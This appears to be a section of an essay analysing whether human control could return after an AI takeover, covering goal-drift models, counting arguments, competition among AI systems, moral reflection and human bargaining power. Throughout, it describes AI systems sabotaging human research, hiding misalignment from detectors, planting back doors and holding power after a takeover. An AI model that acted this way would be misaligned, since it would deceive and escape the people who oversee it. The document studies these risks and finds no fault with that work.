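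A rational AI would accept some risk that its successor is misaligned. Let *h* be how much of its goal the AI would achieve by halting, *s* how much an aligned successor would achieve, and *q* the chance that the successor is aligned. If a misaligned successor would achieve nothing, building one is worthwhile when *q s* > *h*. An AI that expected an aligned successor to achieve ten times as much as halting would accept any chance of alignment above 10%. If it already had most of what it wanted, it would need to be nearly certain. So an AI with modest goals is more likely to halt than one that wants to fill the galaxy with paperclips.

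Rivals could change this calculation. If another AI is about to build a stronger system, halting may achieve almost nothing, and then almost any gamble looks better than halting. Christiano describes the same danger for well-intentioned developers, whose less careful competitors might race ahead and let their systems' values change. Humans are already in a similar position, as companies that fear superintelligence build towards it because they expect others to.

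Salib thinks AI systems could escape the trap more easily than people. They might show one another their code to verify their intentions, and exact copies could predict one another's choices. There might also be only a handful of systems able to build a successor at first, whereas dozens of human laboratories can advance the field. He suggests, too, that the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the others do, than to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the others do. These are fair reasons to think that a halt could hold. But showing code only helps if the others can understand it, and an AI that could fully understand another's goals would have solved much of the alignment problem, so it might no longer need the halt.

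### Whether the AI would side with humans

Some people on forums find this reassuring, and suggest that a human-level AI that fears its successors as much as we do might help us prevent superintelligence. The idea has some merit. An AI that wants paperclips has no use for a smarter AI that wants balloons, and might well prefer sharing the world with only humans to sharing it with that AI too.

But a common enemy does not give people control over the AI. Salib imagines that AI systems might stop humans from advancing the field by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code, damaging their hardware and producing false results that lead to dead ends. This might protect people from a worse fate, but it would be sabotage. An AI in power would have even more reason to sabotage research, because the successor it should fear most is one that people had aligned with themselves. Any alliance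 would cover only the systems that both sides wanted to prevent. If people helped to solve alignment under the AI's supervision, it could use the solution to bind a successor to its own goals.

A halt would leave people with a weaker ruler. This would help them somewhat, because each more capable successor would make it harder for humans to retake power, and a ruler of roughly human ability might one day make a mistake that they could exploit. It might also need their labour for longer. But people would then be regaining control by force or bargaining, rather than through a change in the AI's values.

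This weakens the hope that value drift will restore human control. If the first AI can align its successors, they will keep pursuing its aims. If it cannot, and knows this, it has reason to stop building successors, in which case it stays in power itself. Both outcomes belong with *k*, the case in the opening argument where the ruling goals do not change. The halt could also be temporary, since an AI that later solved alignment could then build successors that share its goals.

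Values could still drift across successors if the AI fails to see the risk, sees it and gambles anyway, or is forced by rivals to accept it. Tomasik's doubts suggest that these are real possibilities, especially if many AI systems share power. But in these cases the drift would come from error, desperation or competition, and nobody would be trying to bring about human control.

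## Why undirected drift would seldom lead back

Training errors, changing concepts and shifts in influence among AI systems could alter the ruling goals without anyone intending it. If these changes favour no particular outcome, the drift is undirected. Step 4 of the opening argument is that such drift is unlikely to restore human control.

That step claims that goals favouring restoration are a small part of the possible goals, and that undirected drift starting outside this part is unlikely to enter it. The second claim does not follow from the first. Someone who wandered a town's streets at random for long enough would pass every house, although each house takes up little of the town. Whether drifting goals would behave the same way depends on how many ways goals can vary, whether that variation has limits, and how long the drift lasts.

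### Drift as a random walk

Brownian motion, the continuous random wandering of a pollen grain in water, can serve as a model of drift. In this model, each possible set of goals is a point in a space, with similar goals close together. Each dimension is one way goals can vary independently, such as how much an AI values human welfare or how much it values its own survival. The goals that favour restoration fill a ball of radius *r*. The first controlling AI's goals lie outside the ball, at a distance *R* from its centre, and its successors' goals wander from there.

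A standard theorem gives the chance that the wandering goals ever reach the ball. If the space has one or two dimensions, they are certain to reach it. If the number of dimensions, *d*, is three or more,

P(ever reaching the ball) = (*r*/*R*)ᵈ⁻².

To prove the formula, let *x* be the point's current distance from the centre of the ball. As the point wanders, the expected value of 1/*x*ᵈ⁻² stays at its starting value, 1/*R*ᵈ⁻². If the point reaches the ball, the quantity ends at 1/*r*ᵈ⁻². Otherwise, the point wanders off to infinity and the quantity shrinks to zero. So if *p* is the chance of reaching the ball, *p*/*r*ᵈ⁻² must equal 1/*R*ᵈ⁻², which gives *p* = (*r*/*R*)ᵈ⁻². In two dimensions, the logarithm of *x* has the constant expected value instead. It grows without limit at great distances, and a similar calculation gives a chance of 1.

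*Stirring two grains of sand* (2014) is about balls that a particle pushes around as it moves by Brownian motion. In two dimensions the particle can move on an infinite plane, because it will always come back and push the balls again. In three or more dimensions it would eventually leave for good, so the paper confines it to a torus, a finite space in which anything that leaves on one side re-enters on the other.

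The chance of reaching the ball falls quickly as the number of dimensions rises:

| Dimensions | Start at twice the ball's radius (*R* = 2*r*) | Start just outside the ball (*R* = 1.1*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Certain | Certain |
| 3 | 50% | 91% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 47% |
| 50 | About 1 in 281 trillion | 1% |

Undirected drift would seldom lead back because most movement in a space with many dimensions is sideways. A person who stands near a lamp post and steps sideways ends up slightly farther from it. In fifty dimensions, 49 of the 50 independent directions are sideways, so aimless movement tends to increase the distance.

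Starting near the ball therefore helps less than one might expect. In fifty dimensions, drift would have an even chance of reaching the ball only if the first AI's goals lay outside it by no more than about 1.5% of its radius. An AI that almost favoured human self-rule could still have a long line of successors, none of which favoured it.

### What the model takes for granted

These numbers are less exact than they look. Nobody knows how many dimensions the space of goals has, or whether "dimension" is even the right way to describe how goals differ. Only the dimensions that affect restoration matter to the calculation. If restoration depended only on how strongly a ruler wanted to keep power, there would be one such dimension, and drift would be certain to reach the right values eventually.

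Restoration may require more than that. A willing ruler would have to pick out humans as the ones to receive power, and care whether they govern themselves, not just whether they are comfortable. It would have to give this more weight than whatever else it wanted power for, and it would have to want to hand over power soon, not after some project lasting a million years. These are four requirements rather than two, but they may not be independent. For example, a general disposition to defer to people might satisfy all four.

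The model also assumes that goals change in small steps. A successor trained from scratch might have goals with little relation to its predecessor's. Each generation would then be more like a random draw from the space than a step through it. The predecessor's distance from the ball would no longer matter, and the chance of success in each generation would be the ball's share of the whole space. If the space were a ten-dimensional ball with twice the radius, that share would be 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

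Finally, the model assumes that drift has no preferred direction. A steady pressure towards the ball, which training on human writing might supply, could make reaching it likely in any number of dimensions, and a steady pressure away from it could make reaching it very unlikely even in one dimension.

### If the possibilities are limited

The best objection is that the space of possible goals is finite. An AI system runs on a machine with finite memory, so it can have only finitely many sets of goals. Drift can miss the ball forever in an infinite space, but in a finite space with no traps, random wandering returns to every region again and again, however many dimensions there are. One return may be enough, because a ruler that gave power back to humans might leave them able to prevent another takeover.

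This is correct about what happens eventually, but the wait could be extremely long. Suppose the ball is at the centre of a ten-dimensional round space with ten times the ball's radius, and the wandering point bounces off the outer wall. Starting from the wall, the point takes on average about 25 million times as long to reach the ball as it would take to get from the centre to the wall.

The ruling AI might lock in its goals, or humans might die out, before drift leads back to human control. Either event would end the chance of a return.

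Let *h* be the chance that human control returns in any one generation of AI systems, *l* the chance that the rulers lock in goals that exclude it, and *e* the chance that humans die out. Suppose that these chances never change and that at most one of the three events happens in a generation. For restoration to come first, and to come in generation *n*, nothing must happen for *n* − 1 generations and then humans must regain control. The chance of this is (1 − *h* − *l* − *e*)ⁿ⁻¹ *h*. Adding up these chances for every *n* gives

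P(restoration comes first) = *h* / (*h* + *l* + *e*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 0.1% and that *l* and *e* are 1% each. The chance that restoration comes first is then 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, and the first of the three events happens after about 48 generations on average. If *l* and *e* were also 0.1%, the chance would be one in three. If both were zero, it would be 100%, as the objection says. Someone who accepts the objection therefore has to argue that lock-in and extinction are unlikely compared with restoration, not just that restoration is possible.

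None of these inputs is based on evidence, and the rates would probably not stay constant. The risk of extinction might fall almost to zero if early AI rulers decided to keep people alive, but with *h* and *l* as before, that would raise the chance of restoration only to about 9%. The chance of lock-in might rise as AI systems became better at preserving their goals. It is also easy to set *h* too high, because it is the chance that humans actually regain control, not just that a willing ruler appears. Such a ruler might be gone by the next generation, before it had dealt with its rivals or taught people to govern.

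The same race takes most of the comfort out of the cases with one or two dimensions. Imagine that restoration depends on a single dimension, and that the right values are ten times as far away as the goals typically move in one generation. Drift would certainly cover the distance in the end. But if lock-in and extinction together have a 2% chance in each generation, the chance that drift gets there first is only about 14%. (For a distance *x*, measured in typical changes per generation, and a combined risk *c*, the chance is *e* to the power −*x*√(2*c*), where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718….)

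### Whether alignment wears away like heat

The argument so far assumes that goals favouring restoration are rare. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine a closely related idea about AI systems that humans still control. Their *Alignment Drift Hypothesis* is that an AI that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. They suggest this could happen even if the modifications select for alignment, provided developers rely on fixed, imperfect tests of it.

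They imagine an AI agent with a long-term memory, whose attitudes shift as its memories accumulate. At first the changes are obvious and the developers correct them. Later the agent becomes more strategic and hides its new values, so the developers start using lie detectors. Each time a detector goes off, the developers adjust the agent until the alarms stop. But nobody corrects the changes the detectors miss, so those changes become more common.

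The case for the hypothesis rests partly on an analogy with entropy. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, with fast molecules inside and slow ones outside. Random motion spreads the heat out because there are far more ways for it to be spread out than concentrated. An aligned AI is also in an unusual state, so chaotic changes to its weights or memory should tend to move it to a more ordinary one. Developers can counter this by selecting for alignment, just as a burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out, but a fixed test can provide only a limited amount of selection before the system finds its gaps. Researchers already see something like this when a language model trained for too long against a fixed scoring system learns to fill its answers with whatever words score well.

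Clymer and colleagues then raise a good objection to their own argument. An AI that successfully hides its misalignment is also in an unusual state, so why should systems drift from alignment to hidden misalignment, and not the other way? One answer is that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, but as far as they know, nobody has tested whether this is true of real neural networks.

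One of their two toy models simulates 10,000 agents that all start out aligned but differ in how likely they are to drift and how easy they are to detect. Alignment in this population declines only with the logarithm of the number of rounds of selection, because selection removes the agents that drift fastest and those that remain take longer and longer to drift. How fast alignment declines depends heavily on the starting population. If few of the original agents drift slowly, a lot of misalignment can build up undetected before the decline levels off.

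The other model has only four parameters and learns by gradient descent, the method of small corrections used to train neural networks. One parameter is the detector's bias. If a system is 80% aligned and the bias adds 10 points, the detector reports 90%. Whenever the detector reports a problem, training makes the system more aligned but also makes the detector a little less reliable, so undetected misalignment accumulates. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for biasing the detector, alignment no longer fell to zero. The penalty represents the possibility that fooling a detector would damage abilities the system needs for other work.

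Their experiment did not settle the question. They fine-tuned (trained further) two language models and gave them dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting themselves. A version of LLaMA with 70 billion parameters hardly drifted. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which does not fit the hypothesis either. They could not explain the difference, and both models are now old. They also mention that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's written reasoning appeared mostly benign, although its developers did not train it to be harmless or honest. Overall, they guess that the hypothesis will turn out to be either wrong or not much of a problem.

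If the hypothesis were true, it would support step 4 fairly directly, because a process that moves aligned systems away from alignment is unlikely to move misaligned ones towards it. But step 4 does not depend on the hypothesis, because alignment might be easy to preserve and still very hard to reach by accident.

The simulated population may be the most useful part for thinking about AI rulers, because if an AI ruler screened its successors for loyalty, the survivors would likewise be the slow drifters. If *h* starts at 0.1% and falls in inverse proportion to the number of generations, as the rate of drift roughly does in the simulation, the chance of restoration is about 0.4% when *l* and *e* are 1% each, compared with about 5% if *h* stays constant. Clymer and colleagues compare AI agents to citizens of an authoritarian country who become rebels about once a decade, while the regime spends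 a tenth of national income on finding them. They offer this as a reason to think that developers could keep AI loyal, but it seems an equally good reason to think that an AI ruler could do so.

Their story helps the optimist in one way, because detectors miss some changes. A successor might secretly come to favour human self-rule, pass the screening and act when it had the chance. But many kinds of hidden disloyalty have nothing to do with humans, and if friendly goals are rare, most secretly disloyal successors would want something else.

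### Counting goals

The chance that undirected drift would restore human control depends on whether goals that favour humans are rare, and on what "rare" means. The usual case for their rarity is a *counting argument*: an AI could have many more unfriendly goals than friendly ones, so without a special reason to expect friendly goals, we should expect unfriendly ones.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a version of this argument that Joe Carlsmith discusses in a report on scheming. A schemer is an AI that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Very many goals could give an AI a reason to scheme, but an AI that does well in training without scheming needs fairly specific goals. So, according to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

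Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are about 100 million possible problems, so the network could answer those 992 correctly and give any answers at all to the rest. The number of ways to do this has about 430 million digits, and in almost all of them nearly every new problem is answered wrongly. A counting argument therefore implies that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add. Larger networks, which can represent even more wrong answers, usually do better still. Bad networks are also possible. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on anything else, and found them close to good ones.

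Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that all possibilities are equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If the only two are that something happens and that it doesn't, then everything has a 50% chance. Belrose and Pope think that applying the rule to an AI's goals instead of its behaviour doesn't help, because goals are probably not a separate part of the machine that explains the behaviour. On their view, an AI learns many habits that depend on context, and "goal" is a name that people give to the resulting pattern. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

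Readers of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected that it counts patterns of behaviour when it should count networks. A simple rule such as addition is one pattern of behaviour, but a great many different networks can produce it, because much of each network can vary without affecting the answers. A table of arbitrary answers uses far more of the network and leaves less of it free to vary. If we count networks, simple rules are common, and counting predicts that networks will learn to add. One reader therefore regards counting arguments and arguments from simplicity as two versions of the same argument. The objection defends counting as a method, but it does not show that friendly goals are rare, because that now depends on whether they are simple.

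Another reader doubted that much about training can be inferred from the claim that "most goals are wrong", and cited an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an AI on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds was enough to fix this, although a vast number of other goals would still have fitted the training. The reply was that the unwanted ways of generalising from training vastly outnumber the wanted ones, even after giving more weight to what a network is likely to learn. The doubter answered that this argument would seem to rule out image classifiers, chat assistants and everything else that deep learning already does well. Nobody in the exchange had measured how common either kind of generalisation is.

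Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume of the region of weights in which a trained network behaves in nearly the same way. Their method changes the weights in random directions and measures how far they can move before the network's behaviour changes noticeably. Networks that had memorised their training data, and did badly on new data, occupied smaller regions than networks that did well. This supports the idea that general rules are common when measured by volume, and it would explain why the crude count of wrong answers misleads.

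Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a particular small language model, or one that behaves almost identically, is one in a number with 360 million zeros. Random changes to a ruling AI's weights would therefore be far more likely to break it than to give it a new purpose. A broken AI would not rule for long, so the drift that matters is among systems that still work, and no one has estimated what share of those systems would favour humans. Scherlis and Belrose also note that training by sampling networks evenly would take unrealistically long. If drift among successors is similarly slow to cover the possibilities, the goals it starts from will matter for a very long time.

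A more basic doubt is whether "rare" has a definite meaning here. A 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw a random chord (a straight line across a circle). The probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how we draw it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. All three methods are reasonable, and the word "random" doesn't determine which to use. In the same way, the share of goals that are friendly depends on how we measure the space of possible goals.

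A reader replied that friendly goals would be a tiny share of almost any map, unless someone drew the map to make them large. This reasonable reply is probably the best defence of step 4. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the sets of DNA that could produce a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are not hard for a selection process to produce. The author allows that counting provides some evidence, which is more than Belrose and Pope allow, but thinks it should carry less weight the further it is from how systems are really made.

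The example of the legs is persuasive, but there, as with the learned addition and the moved coin, a selection process strongly favoured the result. Undirected drift favours nothing, so these examples do not show that it would lead to friendly goals. They do suggest that very little real change in AI goals would be undirected, because the successors would be products of training. The critics of counting therefore give us reason to lower *u* in the opening argument, but no reason to think that undirected drift would lead to restoration more often.

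Some of the probability removed from *u* would go to *k*, the chance that successors keep the first AI's goals. Belrose and Pope are optimistic because networks tend to generalise the way their trainers want. After a takeover, however, an AI would do the training, and good generalisation would help it pass on its own goals.

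## Where competition, reflection and dependence on humans would push AI goals

Training, reflection and competition would shape the goals of AI successors, so most changes in those goals would probably be systematic rather than random. The step most worth doubting in the opening argument is therefore step 5, which says that no steady pressure on AI goals favours restoring human control. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill on how good the future is likely to be, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to make them. Goals that favour human control could likewise be rare among possible goals and still easy to reach, if something pushed AIs towards them.

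### Competition among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection occurs in any population, biological or not, where members differ, later members resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems would probably meet these conditions, because they would differ in goals and abilities, developers would build new versions from old ones, and the most effective designs would spread fastest. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, in the sense that their behavior spreads their own kind at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

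One of his examples concerns side constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goals. A company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI may seldom break the law, but it can do so whenever that is profitable and safe. It therefore does better on average, and its design spreads. A duty to obey humans would similarly handicap an AI whose competitors had no such duty.

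Hendrycks describes a world in which people still choose which AI systems to run. In that world, deferring to humans helps an AI stay in use, because people keep systems that are useful to them or appear to be. After an AI takeover, an AI that deferred to humans would still have to wait for their decisions and turn down opportunities they disliked, but no one with power would favour it for doing so.

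The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the mathematics behind his argument, separates two ways in which a population can change. Let *z* be how far an AI system defers to humans, *w* the number of successors it has, and Δ*z* the difference in deference between the system and its successors. If *w̄* is the average number of successors and Δ*z̄* is the change in the population's average deference, then

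*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

The first term measures selection and is negative if systems that defer tend to have fewer successors. The second term is the average change in goals between one AI and the next, whether from training errors, reflection, deliberate design or anything else.

The equation shows why Robin Hanson expects the ruling values to drift even if designers protect each AI's values. Perfect copying would make the second term zero but would not necessarily affect the first. Hanson does not think AI makes this problem much worse. Human culture can already produce a very wide range of values, and he expects AI systems at first to take on roles that people once held, or similar ones. But AI systems may lack the stability that similar brains give to human values, and an AI that replaced a judge after a takeover would, unlike the judge, not have to answer to people.

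The more deference reduces a system's number of successors, the faster it would disappear. If systems that defer have a fraction *c* fewer successors than the others in each generation, their ratio to the others after *n* generations is the starting ratio times (1 − *c*)ⁿ. With *c* at 5%, a majority of 99 to 1 would become a minority after about 90 generations. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime. If there were only tens of major improvements, as Christiano suggests, selection would have far fewer generations in which to act. With *c* still at 5%, the ratio after ten generations would be 59 to 1. However, stronger systems could also gain wealth and territory within a single generation.

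Drift would meanwhile create some new systems that defer. If a fraction *m* of the successors of non-deferring systems begin to defer in each generation, and all successors of deferring systems also defer, the share of deferring systems settles at *m*/*c*. If *m* is 0.1% and *c* is 5%, that share is 2%. Competition might therefore never eliminate AI systems that favour human control, but it would keep them a small minority.

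Selection can also act on ideas that AI systems pass to one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that harmful ideologies have always been limited by their need for living people to spread them. An ideology that spread through AI systems would not have this limit. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm so far is small. But ideas that spread easily among AI systems are not necessarily good for people, and nothing in this process favors the idea that humans should rule.

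Competition might stop. Hendrycks grants that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent natural selection, and a lone ruler would have no rivals. In either case, the first term in the Price equation would be zero. This would remove a pressure against deference but wouldn't create a pressure towards it.

Reputation is a more promising idea, because an AI that treated weak parties well might more easily win the trust of other AI systems, some of which would be weak themselves. Hendrycks expects AI systems to cooperate with one another but leave humans out, much as people rarely cooperate with ravens. He may be too pessimistic, since people do judge one another partly by how they treat animals. But people can earn a good reputation without putting animals in charge, and AIs might likewise earn one without returning control to humans.

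### When means become ends

*Intrinsification* is the process by which an agent comes to want something for its own sake that it first wanted only as a means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses money as an example. People aren't born wanting money, but having it so often goes with getting other things that the brain comes to treat it as a reward, and some people keep accumulating it with no plan to spend it. An AI that learns from rewards might similarly come to seek whatever conditions usually accompany its success. Power is an obvious candidate because it accompanies success at nearly everything.

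This would make restoration less likely in cases where instrumental convergence would still allow it. An AI that values power only as a means has no reason to keep it once its goals are complete or have changed into ones that power does not serve. If successors inherited a desire for power for its own sake, they would always have a reason to keep it, and their other goals could drift a long way without making them more willing to step down.

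Intrinsification might also work in people's favour. While an AI ruler needed human labour, its successes would often coincide with its workers being content, and it might come to value their contentment for its own sake. But power would accompany success more reliably, and would still do so once the AI no longer needed workers. And an AI that learned to value people who were content to work for it would not necessarily value people governing themselves.

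Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs of intrinsification in four language models from 2024. Each model managed a simulated investment fund whose final goal was to minimise carbon emissions. Its instructions were to pursue profit first, as a temporary step, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund had met a target. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and more so after a longer period of seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its instructions almost perfectly after 64. The models were generally better at buying shares that suited the emissions goal than at selling the ones that didn't.

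When Arike and colleagues replaced a model's earlier replies with random strings, the models that had drifted most also tended to have the most trouble returning to the task. This suggests they were copying the pattern of their earlier actions rather than valuing profit for its own sake, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The difference might not matter much to people waiting to regain control. Handing back power would be rather like selling the old shares, and an AI could fail to do it out of habit as well as desire.

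Newer models resist goal drift better, but they can pick it up from weaker ones. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations with models released in 2025. Most resisted messages urging them to abandon their goal. Yet when they took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction. In the hardest version, with a temporary goal lasting 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten rounds. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell what they already held.

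An AI successor that took over its predecessor's records and unfinished projects might inherit habits in the same way, even if its own training had given it different goals. This is an extrapolation, since both experiments tested goals set by written instructions and tracked them through a single run, not across generations of training.

### Whether reflection would lead to respect for human self-rule

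One hope is that AI systems would reason their way to better values. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work Hendrycks discusses, describes how people have gradually extended compassion from their family and tribe to other nations and races. If they did this partly by discovering moral truths through reasoning, systems that reason better than people should discover more of them.

Respect for human self-rule is plausibly among the truths in question, because moral theories that disagree about much else tend to support it. Kantians hold that beings who can reason must never be treated merely as means to someone else's ends. Republican theorists object to domination even by kind masters. Many utilitarians think that people are usually the best judges of their own interests. The very common belief that one should give back what one had no right to take would also count against an AI keeping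 power it had seized. Even if the AI could not tell which theory was correct, it would find that several of them support human self-rule. If it was unsure of its own judgement, it might also want someone else to be able to correct it.

Unlike the hope for undirected drift, this argument does not rely on luck. If it is right, more capable successors would be more likely to restore human control, so humans would have the least reason to fear the AI systems that were hardest to resist.

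In his introduction to the essay he wrote with Moorhouse, Will MacAskill calls an outcome of this kind "widespread, accurate, and motivational moral convergence". Future decision-makers would avoid all major moral mistakes, want to promote good outcomes and be able to do so. Restoring human control would require less, since an AI could be wrong about many moral questions and still be right about whether to return control to humans. But it would also have to want to act on that belief and be able to do so.

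Hendrycks lists three assumptions behind the idea that intelligent AI would be safe because it would be moral: moral claims are true or false in a way that reason can discover, the true ones are good for humans when AI systems apply them, and AI systems that know what is right act on it. Human control requires a fourth assumption, that morality tells a ruling AI to give power back. If each of the four has a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24%. This estimate is a guess, though a reasonable one for an optimist, and 24% is far from negligible.

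True morality may not be good for humans. Hendrycks points out that a utilitarian AI might replace people with digital minds that produced more pleasure from the same space and energy. A Kantian AI would not kill people or lie to them, but might do little to help them flourish. He also considers John Rawls's proposal that a fair society is one that people would choose without knowing their place in it. An AI that followed Rawls might protect the worst-off members of society but not count humans as members, just as people who try the thought experiment rarely consider that they might be animals.

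A moral AI might also have good reasons to keep power. It could believe that humans would start wars, mistreat animals or digital minds, or build another AI with worse values. It might intend to return power once humans were ready, but never judge them ready. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, warned Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that a small group of people living comfortably on an acre of land might come to seem "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings with stronger moral claims.

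Duvenaud replies that people should stay in charge and decide such questions for themselves. If creating those beings would be wonderful, a flourishing humanity could choose to create them. An AI that accepted this reply would have a good reason to return power. But Duvenaud thinks that what is good ultimately depends on what is in people's heads, which makes it natural to leave the decision to people. Those who hope for moral convergence usually hold the opposite view, that moral truth is there for any sufficiently good reasoner to find. An AI confident that it had found the truth would have less reason to let humans decide. Optimists therefore need an AI that believes moral truth can be discovered but isn't too confident in its own conclusions.

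If orthogonality is true, the link between knowing what is right and doing it is also weak. Some philosophers object that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. But an AI might predict perfectly which acts humans would call right, and use those predictions to manage humans, without making such a judgement itself. If it did judge an act to be right, other motives could still outweigh its motivation to do it, as they often do in people.

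Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral views will converge even in a future that humans shape. According to an AI-generated abstract of their essay, they argue that if there is a correct moral view, it may be too alien to motivate anyone, and that if there isn't, people who start from different values are unlikely to arrive at the same specific ones. Both problems would probably be worse for AI rulers that began with goals unlike ours.

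Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial agreement with trade is more plausible, because a minority that cared about the good could bargain for it. Even if only 2% of AI systems went on favouring human control despite competition, they could then be of some help to humans. If the majority mainly wanted to expand into space and cared little about the Earth, a friendly minority might buy the Earth from them and return it to humans. Humans would then have a reserve like the one Bales imagines, but they would also be useful as hostages. A rival could threaten them to extract concessions from the AI systems that cared about them, and Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such threats could cancel out or even reverse the gains from trade.

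### Dependence on human labour

AI rulers would need people until machines could replace them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest account of why this matters, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well. For over a century, about 60% of national income in the United States has gone to workers, so most businesses need customers who are workers.

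States show the effect most clearly. They have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to bring about mass education and wider political rights. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

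This is the best argument that an outside pressure could return control to humans, because people whose work was needed have sometimes gained real power as well as decent treatment. Dependence on humans might even reverse the effect of competition. If several AI systems depended on people who could choose which system to work for, the systems that people trusted would grow faster. Deference would then be an advantage, and *c* in the earlier calculation would be negative.

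But rulers do not always have to offer something in return for work. Slave economies also depended on human labour, and that dependence was a reason to keep people enslaved. Workers have most bargaining power when their work is skilled and hard to supervise, when they can leave, and when they can act together. An AI ruler could watch every worker constantly and detect a strike while people were still planning it. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI could also replace police and soldiers, which would remove the people best placed to refuse an order.

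The pressure would also weaken over time. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI can do everything. Wages can rise because the few tasks that still need people limit total output. Human bargaining power under AI rule might follow a similar course. If AI systems could design chips and run factories but still needed people to repair power lines, a strike by electricians would be very effective. That leverage would last only until somebody built a robot that could repair the lines, and an AI ruler that understood this would build that robot first.

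If control passed gradually to AI systems, humans might still legally own most of the economy and could hope to live on its profits once nobody needed their work. Duvenaud compares such owners to the English aristocracy, which owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, and to kings who became figureheads. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not collect a small rent forever, and that keeping them alive might be very cheap. But humans would not be in control if AI systems could stop the payments, and human property rights might not survive a violent takeover.

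Dependence on humans mostly changes an AI's behavior rather than its goals. An AI that made concessions because it needed electricians would have reason to withdraw those concessions when it no longer needed them. To regain control, people would have to use the period of dependence to secure something that would last after it ended.

### Rival AI systems and human allies

AI systems whose goals had diverged might fight one another, and the weaker side might look for human allies. Drift would then help people without making any AI friendlier. This possibility challenges step 1 of the opening argument, because people who could never defeat a united group of AI systems might still determine which side won if the group split.

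*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI systems trying to seize power could behave like the conquistadors, allying with human factions, playing them off against one another, and offering advanced weapons in return for protection and resources. They could also hire people to do physical work and guard their hardware. An AI with AI enemies might want similar help after a takeover. But the comparison with the conquistadors is discouraging, because the Tlaxcalans, who helped Hernán Cortés defeat the Aztecs, won privileges that many of their neighbours lacked but still became subjects of the Spanish crown.

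To regain control this way, people would first need something that could decide the outcome. If two AI factions each had 45% of the world's military strength and humans had 10%, whichever faction the humans joined would have the advantage, but if one faction had 60%, human help would make no difference. People might offer skilled labour rather than weapons, or physical access to power stations and data centres that neither faction could reach with its own machines.

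Humans would also need to be able to withhold their help. A faction that could force people to help, or replace them with robots, would have no reason to reward them. A faction could also offer little in return if people competed to help it, so people would need a way to bargain together. Otherwise each faction would recruit its own humans, who would end up fighting one another, and the winning side's reward might go to a small group rather than to humanity.

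People would also have trouble checking what the AI provides. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI systems could put back doors into the technology they build for their allies, as the programmer Ken Thompson once gave himself a hidden way into computers running Unix. An AI that gave people weapons or control software might still be able to switch off what it had given them.

Even if the AI bargained honestly, it might break its promise after winning the war, because it might no longer need its human allies. If only self-interest held it to the promise, it would hand over power only if it stood to lose more by refusing. People would therefore do better to secure power while the war was still undecided. They could demand possession of the chip factories, the power stations and a reliable means of shutting the AI down. A desperate enough AI might agree, but it would know that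 it was giving people the means to remove it, and it might prefer to settle with its AI enemy.

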